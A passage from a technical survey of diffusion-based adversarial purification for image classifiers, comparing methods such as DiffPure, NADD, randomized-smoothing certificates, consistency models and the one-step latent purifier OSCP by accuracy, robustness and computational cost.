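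Random draws during the reverse process cannot remove any perturbation that survives the forward noise, because both samplers start from the same noised image and their outputs depend on it. The draws can only spread the outputs over more of the possible clean images. This spread lowers clean accuracy, which is consistent with DDIM's 3-point advantage at 100 steps, but it may also make it harder for an attacker to push every output into the same wrong class.

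### More forward noise instead

A defender who stops the sampler from adding noise at each step can instead add more noise to the image before sampling starts, which takes no extra network evaluations. Li and colleagues tested this with five DDIM steps on CIFAR-10.

| t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 0.11 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 0.12 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
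| 0.13 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 0.14 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 0.15 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

The original DiffPure, with 100 random steps at t* = 0.1, had 90.49% clean and 45.83% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack. Both values fall between the rows for 0.12 and 0.13, so five deterministic steps can reach roughly the same clean and robust accuracy as 100 random ones, with a twentieth of the network evaluations. The differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the sampling error, but the trend across the table is clear, with clean accuracy falling by 4.5 points and robust accuracy rising by 6.9.

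The large reduction in steps therefore comes almost free on small images. It doesn't improve the exchange between clean and robust accuracy, though.

The same five-step sampler looks less effective on larger photographs. Li and colleagues tested it at t* = 0.15 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DiffPure reached 77.3% clean accuracy and 22.2% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the same budget on all 1,000 classes, which should be the harder task, Lee and Kim had measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and Kang and colleagues had measured 28.13%.

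Li and colleagues' attack is stronger than Lee and Kim's short ImageNet attack, which could explain much of the difference. Five deterministic steps could also work less well on large images because they have more fine detail to rebuild. Attacking a 150-step version in the same way would distinguish between these explanations, but it would take 30 times as many network evaluations.

### Solvers that correct for the curve

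DDIM treats the path from the noised image to the clean one as straight over each stride. Divide an image by √α(t), so that it keeps its full contrast, and let σ be the standard deviation of its noise. The DDIM update then has a very simple form:

new image = old image + (σ_new − σ_old) · ε̂

This is Euler's method, the most basic way to solve a differential equation numerically. It uses the slope at the start of the step for the whole step. A higher-order solver also measures how the slope changes. Heun's method, for example, takes a trial Euler step, evaluates the network again at the endpoint, and repeats the step with the average of the two slopes.

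For example, suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reverse process starts from a noised value of 1 at σ = 1. The exact deterministic path reaches 0.791 at σ = 0.5.

| Method | Evaluations | Result at σ = 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Euler step | 1 | 0.750 | −0.041 |
| Two Euler steps | 2 | 0.770 | −0.021 |
| One Heun step | 2 | 0.800 | +0.009 |

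For the same two evaluations, Heun's method has less than half the error of Euler's. Its advantage grows as steps get shorter, because halving the step size cuts its total error to about a quarter, compared with about half for Euler's. At DiffPure's noise levels on CIFAR-10, however, Euler's error is so harmless that a better solver would barely improve accuracy. A better solver is more useful for purifiers that start from heavy noise.

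Nguyen and colleagues built the purifier NADD on EDM, a diffusion framework that uses the noise level σ directly as its time variable and can sample with Euler or Heun steps. NADD purifies an ImageNet image in 29 steps. On CIFAR-10 it starts at σ = 16, about 47 times DiffPure's 0.34. An ordinary reverse process starting at that noise level would produce an image almost unrelated to the input.

NADD prevents this by repeatedly pulling the image back towards the input, a technique that Nguyen and colleagues call ring proximity correction. The purifier first creates a target by adding a small random vector to the input. For each dataset, the length of that vector lies between 0.75 and 1, so the target sits in a ring-shaped region around the input. Each corrected step then mixes the solver's result with the target:

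next image = (1 − w) · solver's result + w · target

The weight is w = (σ/σ_max)^β, apart from a tiny offset, with β = 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Such small exponents keep w close to 1. Even if σ_max is 80, w is still 0.86 when the corrections stop on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.585) and 0.95 when they stop on ImageNet (σ = 0.78). The target therefore replaces most of the image at every corrected step, and little of the heavy noise can remain.

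The random vector is also too weak to hide an attack. A vector of length 1 changes a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.018 and a value in a 256 × 256 photograph by 0.002. Most of the purification must therefore happen after the corrections stop, when the network smooths an image with little noise as heavily as if it had much more.

Nguyen and colleagues' ablations mostly fit this interpretation. When they never stopped the corrections, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the image. Stopping them earlier in the reverse process, at a higher σ, raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and lowered clean accuracy. Raising the initial noise hardly affected clean accuracy but improved robust accuracy up to σ = 16. That improvement is harder to explain if the corrections overwrite most of the initial noise.

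They also prove that the corrected image stays near the input with high probability if w is close enough to 1. This bound applies when the corrections stop and doesn't cover the later steps. A small distance from an attacked input also isn't evidence of robustness.

NADD adds random noise during the reverse process too, but only to the image from which the network computes each slope. More of this noise increased robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and reduced clean accuracy, the same tradeoff as using DDPM instead of DDIM. Against ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy rose less and soon began to fall as the noise increased.

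### NADD's accuracy and speed

| Test of NADD | Clean accuracy | Robust, PGD+EOT | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, 8/255 | 90.68% | 60.01% | 70.98% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 76.23% | not reported | 44.23% |

With purification, clean accuracy on ImageNet is slightly higher than the 76.13% that PyTorch lists for the older ResNet-50 weights without it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore probably used the newer weights, which would make the loss 4.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the loss is also about 4.6 points if the smaller classifier came from RobustBench.

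On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy under PGD+EOT is 3.7 points higher than that of Lee and Kim's eight-round scheme with the same WideResNet-28-10. NADD is short enough that an attack can compute gradients through the whole process, whereas Lee and Kim had to use surrogates, so the attack on NADD should have been stronger. NADD's corrections add another route for gradients, from the input through the target to the output. With w near 0.9, this route matters a great deal, and omitting it from an attack would overstate robustness. Nguyen and colleagues report using full gradients but leave attacks tailored to the corrections to future work.

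NADD's ImageNet result is harder to compare with those of rival purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues label it as an AutoAttack result, but the rivals' values in the same table come from Lee and Kim's PGD+EOT tests. AutoAttack is usually much weaker against randomized purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD scores 11.6 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD+EOT, and Li and colleagues found a 20-point gap for five-step DiffPure. NADD's claim to a record is based on its 2-point lead over the eight-round scheme on ImageNet. If the label is right, that lead could disappear when both methods face the same attack.

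NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as 47 times faster than the eight-round scheme, but their reported times of 46.98 and 1.08 seconds give a ratio of 43.5. They seem to have rounded 1.08 down to 1 before dividing. NADD is only 3.8 times faster than a single DiffPure run of 100 steps, and 5.7 times faster than a run of 150 steps, the number DiffPure uses on ImageNet.

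The fourfold gain over DiffPure comes almost entirely from taking fewer steps, since NADD takes 29 and DiffPure takes 100, a ratio of 3.4. Fewer steps explain only about half of the larger gain over the eight-round scheme, which takes 21 times as many steps as NADD and, for unexplained reasons, about twice as long per step.

The 29 steps require more than 29 network evaluations, because Heun's method needs two for most steps and NADD's ImageNet model uses a second, smaller network for guidance. Five DDIM steps through DiffPure's network would take about 0.2 seconds at its measured speed, a fifth of NADD's time. NADD may well be more robust than such a purifier on ImageNet, but nobody has tested the two under the same attack.

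### Straightening the path

Researchers can train a network whose paths are nearly straight, instead of trying to follow curved paths more accurately. Rectified flow does this by connecting samples from two distributions with straight lines and training a network to predict the direction of travel. If the learned paths were perfectly straight, one Euler step would cover the whole distance without error.

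Li and colleagues argue that training would collapse if a purifier ran such a flow directly from attacked images to clean ones. The two images in each pair are so similar that a network could get a very small training error by returning its input unchanged. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the squared error per pixel value would be at most 0.004 on the scale of −1 to 1.

Their argument is theoretical, and a small error is not necessarily the smallest possible. A network that removed even part of the perturbation would have a smaller error than one that copied its input. Chen and Lu's MAEP learned to restore clean images from attacked ones without collapsing, although it was also trained to fill in masked patches and was tested only against non-adaptive attacks.

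The objection doesn't apply to a flow between pure noise and clean images, because those pairs are far apart. A purifier could use such a flow as DiffPure uses a diffusion model, by adding noise up to an intermediate level and following the path back. On CIFAR-10, a five-step DDIM sampler already matches the 100-step original, so the flow's straighter paths could save at most four more evaluations.

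## Is a single denoising step enough?

At DiffPure's noise level on CIFAR-10, one evaluation of the diffusion network preserves almost as much clean accuracy as 100. In the *ADBM* tests described above, a single DDIM step came within 2 points of 100 deterministic steps and did slightly better than 100 random ones. With heavier noise, a single step falls behind a deterministic sampler by 3 to 18 points, depending on the classifier.

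### What one evaluation returns

One-shot denoising is a DDIM step that goes all the way to t = 0, so its output is the DDIM formula's estimate of the clean image, x̂₀. The network learns to predict the average of the possible noise draws, and the formula is linear, so x̂₀ approximates the average of all the clean images compatible with the noisy input, weighted by their probability. This averaging loses detail but doesn't invent any. For example, it keeps a cat's outline if the outline is in the same place in all the candidate images, but blurs the whiskers if their positions differ.

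*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that the distance between the one-shot output and this average is bounded by the network's training loss on that noised image. The bound is loose because even a perfect network has a positive loss whenever more than one clean image is possible.

A blurred image can still confuse a classifier. In the earlier two-class example, the average always fell on the same side of zero as the more likely image, so a classifier that split the classes at zero would make no extra mistakes. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to argue against one-shot denoising. Under heavy noise, the average lies close to zero, far from both real images, and a trained classifier has had no training examples there to put its boundary in the right place.

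### Proof by majority vote

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used one-shot denoising to build a defence with provable robustness. They combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without further training. Their system adds fresh noise to many copies of the input, denoises each copy with one network evaluation, classifies the results and returns the most common class. Voting over noisy copies in this way is called randomized smoothing.

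Suppose that a share p of all possible noised copies of a cat photograph are classified as a cat. A perturbation of Euclidean length r shifts the whole cloud of copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the share can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

"Cat" therefore remains the majority prediction as long as r is smaller than the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This argument holds for any denoiser, classifier or attack method, including future attacks.

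In practice, p has to be estimated. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for "cat" at σ = 0.25, p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence and R is 0.57. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.95 with 100,000 copies and 0.80 with 10,000, because a finite sample can't show that p is exactly 1. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers clean accuracy.

These values of σ and R use pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The diffusion model's pixel range is twice as wide, so the system uses the time t at which (1 − α)/α = (2σ)². On the linear schedule, σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to noise levels t* of about 0.145, 0.26 and 0.40. The lowest level, 0.145, is close to DiffPure's setting for ImageNet.

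The table gives results for three classifiers. ViT-B/16 and BEiT are transformers pretrained on larger datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Classifier | σ | Without defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.25 | 95.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 0% |
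| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.5 | 95.2% | 65.8% | 43.7% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.0 | 95.2% | 33.2% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 97.9% | 88.1% | 63.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 53.4% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, BEiT large | 0.25 | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, BEiT large | 0.5 | 88.6% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, BEiT large | 1.0 | 88.6% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |

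At σ = 0.25 the clean-accuracy loss is 5.8 points on ImageNet and 10 to 11 on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0 it reaches 29 points on ImageNet and 62 for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same defence with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured 67.4% clean accuracy. DiffPure scored 67.79% with the same architecture at nearly the same noise level, using 150 evaluations for a single draw. The one-step result relied on a vote over 10,000 copies, so the comparison doesn't show that one step matches 150 for a single draw. If the ResNet-50 used the older weights, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points, compared with 5.8 for BEiT, which suggests that stronger classifiers lose less accuracy from purification.

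The certificates cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks in earlier sections use. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 covers changes to every value only up to about 2.3/255. For a 224 × 224 photograph, a budget of 4/255 allows a length of up to 6.1, while Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy only up to a radius of 3. Certified accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

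### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues report that classifiers are more accurate on one-shot denoised images than on images from the full random reverse process. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one-shot outputs are blurred but mostly faithful to the original, while multi-step outputs look like real photographs of something else. They explain that each random step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original.

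Their own test of a deterministic sampler gave the opposite ranking. The sampler, from the EDM framework, takes 18 steps and 35 network evaluations. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single noised copy of each image, without voting.

| σ | Equivalent t* | WideResNet, one-shot | WideResNet, 35 evaluations | ViT, one-shot | ViT, 35 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.145 | 81.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
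| 0.5 | 0.26 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 35.8% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

The two findings are compatible because the number of steps matters less than whether the sampler adds noise. The *ADBM* results at t* = 0.1 rank in the same order, although the gaps are small.

How much the extra steps help depends on the classifier and the noise level. At σ = 1.0, they add 18 points for the WideResNet but only 3 for the ViT, which seems to tolerate blur much better. Fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images supports this explanation. It raised voted clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 65.8% to 74.5%, so at least about 9 of the 29 points lost were due to unfamiliar images rather than information destroyed by noise.

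Voting raises the ViT's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 88.1% at σ = 0.25 and from 71.6% to 77.0% at σ = 0.5, but lowers it slightly at σ = 1.0, from 50.8% to 49.5%. The drop is probably because a certificate requires more than half of all votes. Under heavy noise, the correct class may come first with only 40% of the votes. The certification procedure then abstains, which counts as an error.

A diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels is also a better one-step denoiser than a model trained at a single level. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model of each kind, using σ = 0.5 as the single level. At that noise level, the ViT correctly classified 72.3% of the images denoised by the full-range model and 60.1% of those denoised by the single-level model.

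### Extra votes and extra noise

*DensePure* replaces the one-shot estimate for each noised copy with 40 random runs of ten steps each. The classifier labels all 40 results, and the majority label counts as that copy's single vote. This raises p, the share of votes on which the certificate depends. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 at σ = 0.25, the certified radius grows from 0.41 to 0.58.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, this procedure raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 56.2% to 64.6%, while clean accuracy barely changed (88.0% to 87.6%). On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 59.8% to 67.0% and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 80.2%.

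The inner vote accounts for the improvement. In the *DensePure* experiments, taking more steps raised certified accuracy only when the vote was included. Without the vote, more steps lowered it, as Carlini and colleagues' explanation predicts. As in the two-class example, voting over many random draws recovers the most likely class, and here it does so without giving the classifier a blurred average.

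The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The 56.2% baseline comes from a re-run of the one-shot method, but Carlini and colleagues had reported 63.0% for that method with the same classifier on the full test set. The gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of 500 images probably doesn't explain all of it. The 40 runs gain only 1.6 points over the reported 63.0%. On ImageNet, the re-run scored higher than the original, at 59.8% versus 54.3%.

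DiffSmooth uses its extra computation on the classifier, which needs much less of it than the diffusion network. After one-shot denoising, it adds a little noise to 21 copies of the result and averages the classifier's outputs. The classifier must be trained on noisy images, so this defence doesn't work with one trained only on clean images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

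| Classifier and defence | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noise-trained, no diffusion | 66.4% | 48.6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, one-shot denoising | 67.4% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, noise-trained, DiffSmooth | 66.2% | 57.8% | 44.2% | 36.8% |
| BEiT, noise-trained, no diffusion | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% |
| BEiT, ordinary, one-shot denoising | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
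| BEiT, noise-trained, DiffSmooth | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% |

Without DiffSmooth's extra noise, the diffusion model adds little accuracy. A BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images and run without a purifier comes within 3 points of the one-shot defence at every radius in the table. The high accuracy that Carlini and colleagues reported therefore comes mostly from a strong classifier. With one-shot denoising, the defender doesn't have to train that classifier on noise, but has to run an additional large network for every prediction.

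DiffSmooth's gain doesn't depend on extra computation either. With 2,000 noised copies, each classified five times, it makes as many classifications as the one-shot defence does with 10,000 copies, but needs only a fifth of the diffusion evaluations. With BEiT as the classifier, it still reaches 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at radius 1.0. At radius 1.5 it drops to 40.1%, probably because even 2,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of only 1.35, so larger radii require heavier noise.

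### Sharper images from one evaluation

A consistency model is trained to jump from any point of a deterministic denoising path to its end, so it can return a sharp image in one evaluation. Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the one-shot estimate with such a model. Because a sharp image can still show the wrong object, they also fine-tuned the model to reduce the perceptual difference between its outputs and the clean originals. They tested 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ViT and 10,000 noised copies, again choosing the best noise level for each radius.

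| Purifier | Evaluations per copy | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model used by Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 29.6% |
| EDM diffusion model | 1 | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| EDM, deterministic path | several | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | 1 | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 1 | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% |

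At every radius, the consistency model scores within a point of the deterministic path it was trained to imitate. Fine-tuning adds about 2 points of certified accuracy but does not improve clean accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 5 points over the original one-shot method, but about 2 of those come from switching to the EDM diffusion model, which a defender can do without a consistency model.

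Fine-tuning the classifier instead of the purifier worked equally well, with 79.8% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning both gave 80.0% and 64.8%. A sharper purifier and a classifier that tolerates blur seem to solve much of the same problem.

On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the fine-tuned consistency model raised clean accuracy from 53% to 69%. That test used only 100 images, and accuracy at radius 0.15 rose only from 32% to 35%.

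Four certified defences from 2025 develop several of these ideas further. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* trains one network to represent noised and clean versions of an image alike, so that it can predict the class in a single pass. It reports better certified results than classical randomized smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* varies the noise level between inputs and keeps diffusion denoising in its base classifiers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses many denoising steps instead of one, guides them towards a better image and extends the certificate to the whole guided process.

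### The cost of a prediction and of a certificate

A one-shot prediction needs one diffusion evaluation, compared with DiffPure's 150 on ImageNet. A certificate needs one evaluation for each noisy copy of the image, with 10,000 copies for an ImageNet photograph and 100,000 for a CIFAR-10 image. On an RTX A6000 GPU, Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds to denoise the 10,000 copies of one photograph and 11 seconds to classify them with a ResNet-50. DiffSmooth, which classifies each copy 21 times, raised the total from 564 to 776 seconds. Denoising the 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image took 90 seconds.

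Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 with a batch size of 32. This is probably the time for the whole batch, since dividing it by 32 gives 0.047 seconds per copy, close to the 0.055 seconds on the A6000.

*DensePure* needs 400 evaluations for each noised copy, or 4 million for one ImageNet certificate. At 0.055 seconds each, they would take about two and a half days on an A6000. Certifying 500 photographs at one noise level would take three and a half years on one GPU, compared with just over three days for the one-shot method.

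A deployed system can classify an input without certifying it by taking a vote over a small sample of noisy copies and abstaining if the vote is too close. Carlini and colleagues use ten copies as an example. The sample size depends on how often the system may be wrong. At a significance level of 0.001, the minimum is eleven copies, because even ten unanimous votes aren't enough. An attacked image near the edge of its certified radius might get only 60% of votes for the right class, and the system would then need about 270 copies for an even chance of giving an answer. That is almost twice as many evaluations as one DiffPure run on ImageNet, but the system can process the copies in parallel on several GPUs.

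### One draw under attack

The certificates also give a guarantee for one-shot denoising without a vote. If an image has a certified radius R, a single noised copy is still classified correctly with probability at least Φ((R − r)/σ) after a perturbation of length r. This bound holds against any attacker who must choose the perturbation before the system draws its noise.

For the ViT on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, 45.3% of images have a certified radius of at least 0.75. After a perturbation of length 0.5, each of these images has at least an 84% chance of being classified correctly. For another 17.7%, with radii between 0.5 and 0.75, the chance is at least 50%. Images with smaller radii add about 2 percentage points to the average accuracy. The average accuracy of a single draw is therefore at least 49% under any attack of length 0.5, compared with 84.9% on clean images.

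This bound can't guarantee robustness at the usual budget of 8/255, because perturbations within that budget can be almost twice as long as the largest radius that σ = 0.25 can certify, so robustness there has to be measured with attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates one-shot denoising under adversarial attacks at different noise levels, and on tasks besides classification. Cutting DDIM from 100 steps to five barely changed robust accuracy in the *ADBM* tests, so a single step might do about as well. However, its blurrier output could also make the classifier easier to fool.

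An adaptive attack with exact gradients could determine whether a single denoising step is enough on CIFAR-10. It would need a hundredth of the forward evaluations that the same attack needs against DiffPure.

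## What is gained and lost by latent-space diffusion and one-step distillation?

Latent-space diffusion and one-step distillation can cut the time to purify an ImageNet photograph from about 11 seconds to 0.1 seconds, while lowering clean accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. How much robustness remains is unclear, because most tests of these purifiers used attacks that probably targeted only the classifier.

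### Diffusion on a compressed image

A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns the pixels into a smaller grid of numbers called the code. The purifier adds noise to the code, a diffusion network removes the noise, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained beforehand to reproduce images from their codes.

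Stable Diffusion v1.5, a public text-to-image model, stores four numbers for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values and its code has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096, so the diffusion network handles a 48th as many numbers. The total computation falls by much less, because the encoder and decoder still have to work at full resolution. Adding up the layers of Stable Diffusion gives these rough totals, in billions of multiply-adds:

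| Part | 256 × 256 image | 512 × 512 image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 140 | 560 |
| Diffusion network, one evaluation | 90 | 390 |
| Decoder | 310 | 1,250 |
| Total | 540 | 2,200 |

Latent-space diffusion helps most when the reverse process is long, because the autoencoder runs only once. With 150 steps, purifying a 256 × 256 image in latent space would take about 14 trillion multiply-adds, compared with 165 trillion for DiffPure. With a single step, the latent model needs about half as many multiply-adds as one evaluation of DiffPure's network.

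Compression also discards detail, so the classifier can make new mistakes even if the purifier adds no noise. Enlarging the image first reduces this problem. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 values, and its code is normally a 48th of that size. If the purifier first enlarges the photograph to 512 × 512, the code has 16,384 values, about a ninth as many as the original photograph.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) enlarges photographs this way in its one-step purifier, OSCP. The paper doesn't report accuracy on images that were only encoded and decoded, but its lowest noise level is close to that case. The table gives the paper's results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The second column follows from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, and the values in a code typically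 vary by about 1.

| t* | Noise standard deviation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Without a purifier, the classifier scored 80.55% on the full test set of 10,000 images. At t* = 0.02 the whole system scored no lower, so the autoencoder probably lowers accuracy by less than 3 points at this image size, and perhaps not at all. OSCP also receives an outline of the input, which may help.

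Latent-space diffusion adds an encoder that an attacker can target. A perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel, but not the change to the latent code, and training an encoder to compress images doesn't necessarily keep that change small. DiffPure adds noise to the pixels, where the defender knows how large the perturbation can be. The certificates of randomized smoothing don't apply to noise in the latent code, because they require noise in the space where the perturbation is bounded.

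### Purifying with a caption

*Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (Singh and Subramanyam, 2023) uses a caption to guide ordinary multi-step latent diffusion. BLIP, a public captioning model, generates the caption from the input image, and the diffusion network uses it when removing the noise. In the paper's examples, BLIP still recognised a truck after an attack had made the classifier label it a ship.

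With t* = 0.1, their purifier lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.76% to 69.09% (7.7 points). With t* = 0.5, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.80% to 90.03% (5.8 points). However, they had fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier on purified images for 15 epochs, so an unmodified classifier would lose more. Fine-tuning also gives up one advantage of purification, which is that the defender doesn't have to change the classifier.

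Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.68% when the attack ignored the purifier, 62.63% under BPDA and 44.96% under BPDA+EOT. None of these attacks used gradients through the diffusion network or the captioning model. DiffPure lost another 35 points when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA+EOT with better gradients, so the true robust accuracy here is probably far below 44.96%. When a caption names the object, BLIP acts as a second classifier, which an adaptive attacker would also try to mislead.

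### One evaluation instead of a path

Consistency distillation trains a consistency model, the student, to predict where the deterministic denoising path of an ordinary diffusion model, the teacher, ends. If x(t) and x(s) lie on the same path, the student f must satisfy the self-consistency condition, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, set out as

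f(x(t), t) = f(x(s), s)

A network that always returned the same grey image would also satisfy this equation. The student therefore has a fixed structure that makes it return its input unchanged when almost no noise remains:

f(x, t) = c_skip(t) · x + c_out(t) · F(x, t)

Here F is the neural network, and as the noise vanishes c_skip approaches 1 and c_out approaches 0.

For each training example, the procedure adds noise to a clean image or code up to some time t. The teacher then takes one solver step back along the path to an earlier time s, which gives an estimate x̂(s). The student predicts the end of the path from x(t), and a slowly updated copy of the student, f⁻, predicts it from x̂(s). Training reduces the distance d between the two predictions:

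loss = d( f(x(t), t), f⁻(x̂(s), s) )

The student's prediction is already correct at the noise-free end of the path. Training makes its predictions at neighbouring points agree, which extends the correct prediction to higher noise levels. In OSCP, neighbouring points are 20 steps apart on a 1,000-step schedule, so a latent code at t* = 0.2 is ten intervals from the end. If predictions at neighbouring points differ by e, the error at t* can reach 10e.

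In the earlier example of normally distributed clean values, a noised value of 1 at σ = 1 becomes 0.791 at σ = 0.5 and ends at 0.707. A perfect consistency model returns 0.707 from either noised value. One-shot denoising returns the average of the possible clean values, which is 0.5 when starting from 1 and 0.632 when starting from 0.791.

At best, a distilled model reproduces the teacher's full deterministic path, so it can't restore information that the noise destroyed.

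### OSCP

Lei and colleagues distilled OSCP from Stable Diffusion v1.5. They changed both the training objective and the way the model receives the image.

Ordinary consistency distillation prepares the student only for random noise. An attacked code also contains an adversarial change δ, and a student that returned its input unchanged at zero noise would preserve δ. Lei and colleagues' objective, Gaussian Adversarial Noise Distillation (GAND), therefore trains on

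z*(t) = √α(t) · z + √(1 − α(t)) · (ε + δ)

where z is the clean code and ε is random noise. The adversarial part shrinks along with the noise, so the path ends at the clean code. A second loss term, with a weight of 0.001, penalises the distance between the student's output and z.

The training examples don't quite match the purifier's inputs in use. At t* = 0.2, GAND includes δ at 50% of its strength, but an attacked code still carries 87% of δ's strength after the forward process.

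The second change, Controlled Adversarial Purification (CAP), guides the student with the edges of the input image. A standard edge detector extracts them, and ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion, feeds them to the diffusion network. CAP doesn't need a caption, which an attacker could manipulate, but the edges still come from the attacked image. The detector's hard thresholds also block ordinary gradients, so an adaptive attack would have to approximate this part of the purifier.

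Lei and colleagues tested the changes separately on 500 images with a ResNet-50, under a 100-iteration PGD attack at 4/255.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public consistency model, neither change | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| GAND only | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| CAP only | 77.0% | 73.2% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% |

The edges seem to account for most of the 2-point gain in clean accuracy. GAND alone makes almost no difference, and the 1.8 points of robust accuracy it adds to CAP could be due to chance in a sample of 500.

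On the full 10,000 test images, OSCP had 77.63% clean accuracy, a loss of 2.9 points, while DiffPure had 75.77%, a loss of 4.8 points. OSCP lost 2.5 points with a ResNet-152. On 500 images, it lost 3.4 points with a ViT-B/16, 4.4 with a Swin-B and 5.0 with a WideResNet-50-2.

Purification took about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 11 seconds for DiffPure with 150 evaluations. The table shows Lei and colleagues' times for 100 DiffPure steps divided by 100, to separate the effect of fewer steps from that of compression.

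| Image size | DiffPure, one evaluation | OSCP, whole purification |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.10 s | 0.05 s |
| 512 × 512 | 0.27 s | 0.1 s |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1.45 s | 0.5 s |

At equal image size, one evaluation of the latent model is two to three times faster than one in pixel space. OSCP loses this advantage on ImageNet because it enlarges photographs to 512 × 512, while DiffPure works at 256 × 256. OSCP takes 0.1 seconds, the same as one DiffPure evaluation, so its hundredfold speed-up comes from taking one step instead of 150.

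The decoder accounts for more than half of OSCP's arithmetic and the diffusion network, including ControlNet, for less than a quarter, so a smaller decoder would save more time than any further improvement to the diffusion.

### How strong were the attacks on OSCP?

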